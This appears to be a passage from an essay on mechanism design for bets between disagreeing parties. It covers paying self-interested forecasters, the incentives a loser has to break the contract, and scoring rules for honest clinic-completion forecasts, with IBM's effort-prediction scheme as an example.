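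The agent might also ask the trustees for forecasts when choosing projects, but it would then have to pay them enough to offset their interest in its choice. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* shows that if the payer knows the value of each outcome to the expert to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The limit falls to δ if the payer always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. But if the payer's interests and the expert's conflict directly, the payment may have to be as large as the expert's whole stake, so an agent that had to offset 40 units for Ana would do better to ask someone else.

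### When the loser wants to break the contract

If a shared agent already holds the fund, the loser has nothing to hand over. Otherwise, the loser may contest the result. Suppose Ana loses a bet on a neutral event, and complying is worth 60 units to her. If a lawsuit costs a tenth of the fund and she has a chance c of overturning the result and winning control, suing is worth 0.9 × (60 + 40c). This exceeds 60 when c is above one sixth, so even a weak case may tempt her.

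When a bet depends on an event that bears on the disagreement, the loser is less tempted to breach because the outcome has partly changed her mind. Ana would sue after a failed pilot only if she put her chances above about 69%, and Ben would sue after a successful one only if he put his chances above about 36%.

Graded shares also help, because they leave the loser with something to forfeit. Suppose Ana loses a bet on a neutral event but would keep 22% of the fund by complying. If a failed lawsuit would cost her that share and a successful one would bring her 73%, she needs a chance of success above about 57% for suing to be worthwhile.

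A loser who feels deceived may break the contract even when suing seems unlikely to be worthwhile. In an interview with Filan, Critch gave the example of agreeing to record their conversation with a service he believed would protect his privacy, when Filan knew it would not. Critch would have signed only because he was misinformed. If the parties share what they know before signing, the loser has less reason to feel cheated.

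When two governments bet against each other, no court can compel the loser to comply. If the loser physically holds the shared resource, it can refuse to hand it over. The governments should therefore place the resource under a neutral operator before the event, or stake only something the winner can take without the loser's help.

### When the parties want each other to influence the event

Sometimes the parties want a bettor to influence the outcome. If Ana is going to build a clinic, Ben wants her to forecast the opening date honestly and to finish as early as she can. For cases like this, Bacon and colleagues designed payment rules that reward accurate forecasts but never reward delay. The trustees could in principle give later control as the reward instead of money.

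From 2009, IBM used a less careful scheme. It recorded managers' predictions of how much effort each software task would take, along with the actual completion times, and recognized the managers and workers with the best scores. Bacon and colleagues found that the scheme did not guarantee honest forecasts or full effort, and did not rule out collusion. The data, much of it self-reported by employees, contained some evidence that workers and managers were colluding.

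Bacon and colleagues assume that nobody can claim to have finished a task before it is done, so the trustees need someone to inspect the clinic. The trustees must also decide whether Ana should forecast each stage separately. Finishing the first stage may tell her how long the second will take, which would make her second forecast more accurate.

Suppose there are two stages and each is equally likely to take two days or four. With probability r, the second takes as long as the first, and otherwise its length is independent. One of Bacon and colleagues' rules gives a fixed bonus C for each forecast, plus a score that depends on the forecast and the completion time. Apart from the bonus, Ana loses 18 points by splitting the job and gains r² points from what she learns, so she will split it if C + r² is at least 18. With a bonus of 17.75, she does so when r is at least 0.5. With a bonus of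 18 or more, she never loses by splitting, even when she learns nothing about the second stage from the first. The trustees should therefore set the bonus high enough to encourage useful forecasts without rewarding pointless ones.

Bacon and colleagues did not find a good way to let workers revise their forecasts as they work. If Ben averages the scores of all Ana's forecasts, she can submit many of them just before she finishes, when she is almost certain of the date. If he asks for a forecast at regular intervals, she may slow down to fit in another. If he weights each forecast by how long it stood, she may linger over the stages she can predict best. Until this problem is solved, Ana should give a date for each stage before starting it, and the trustees should not score later revisions.
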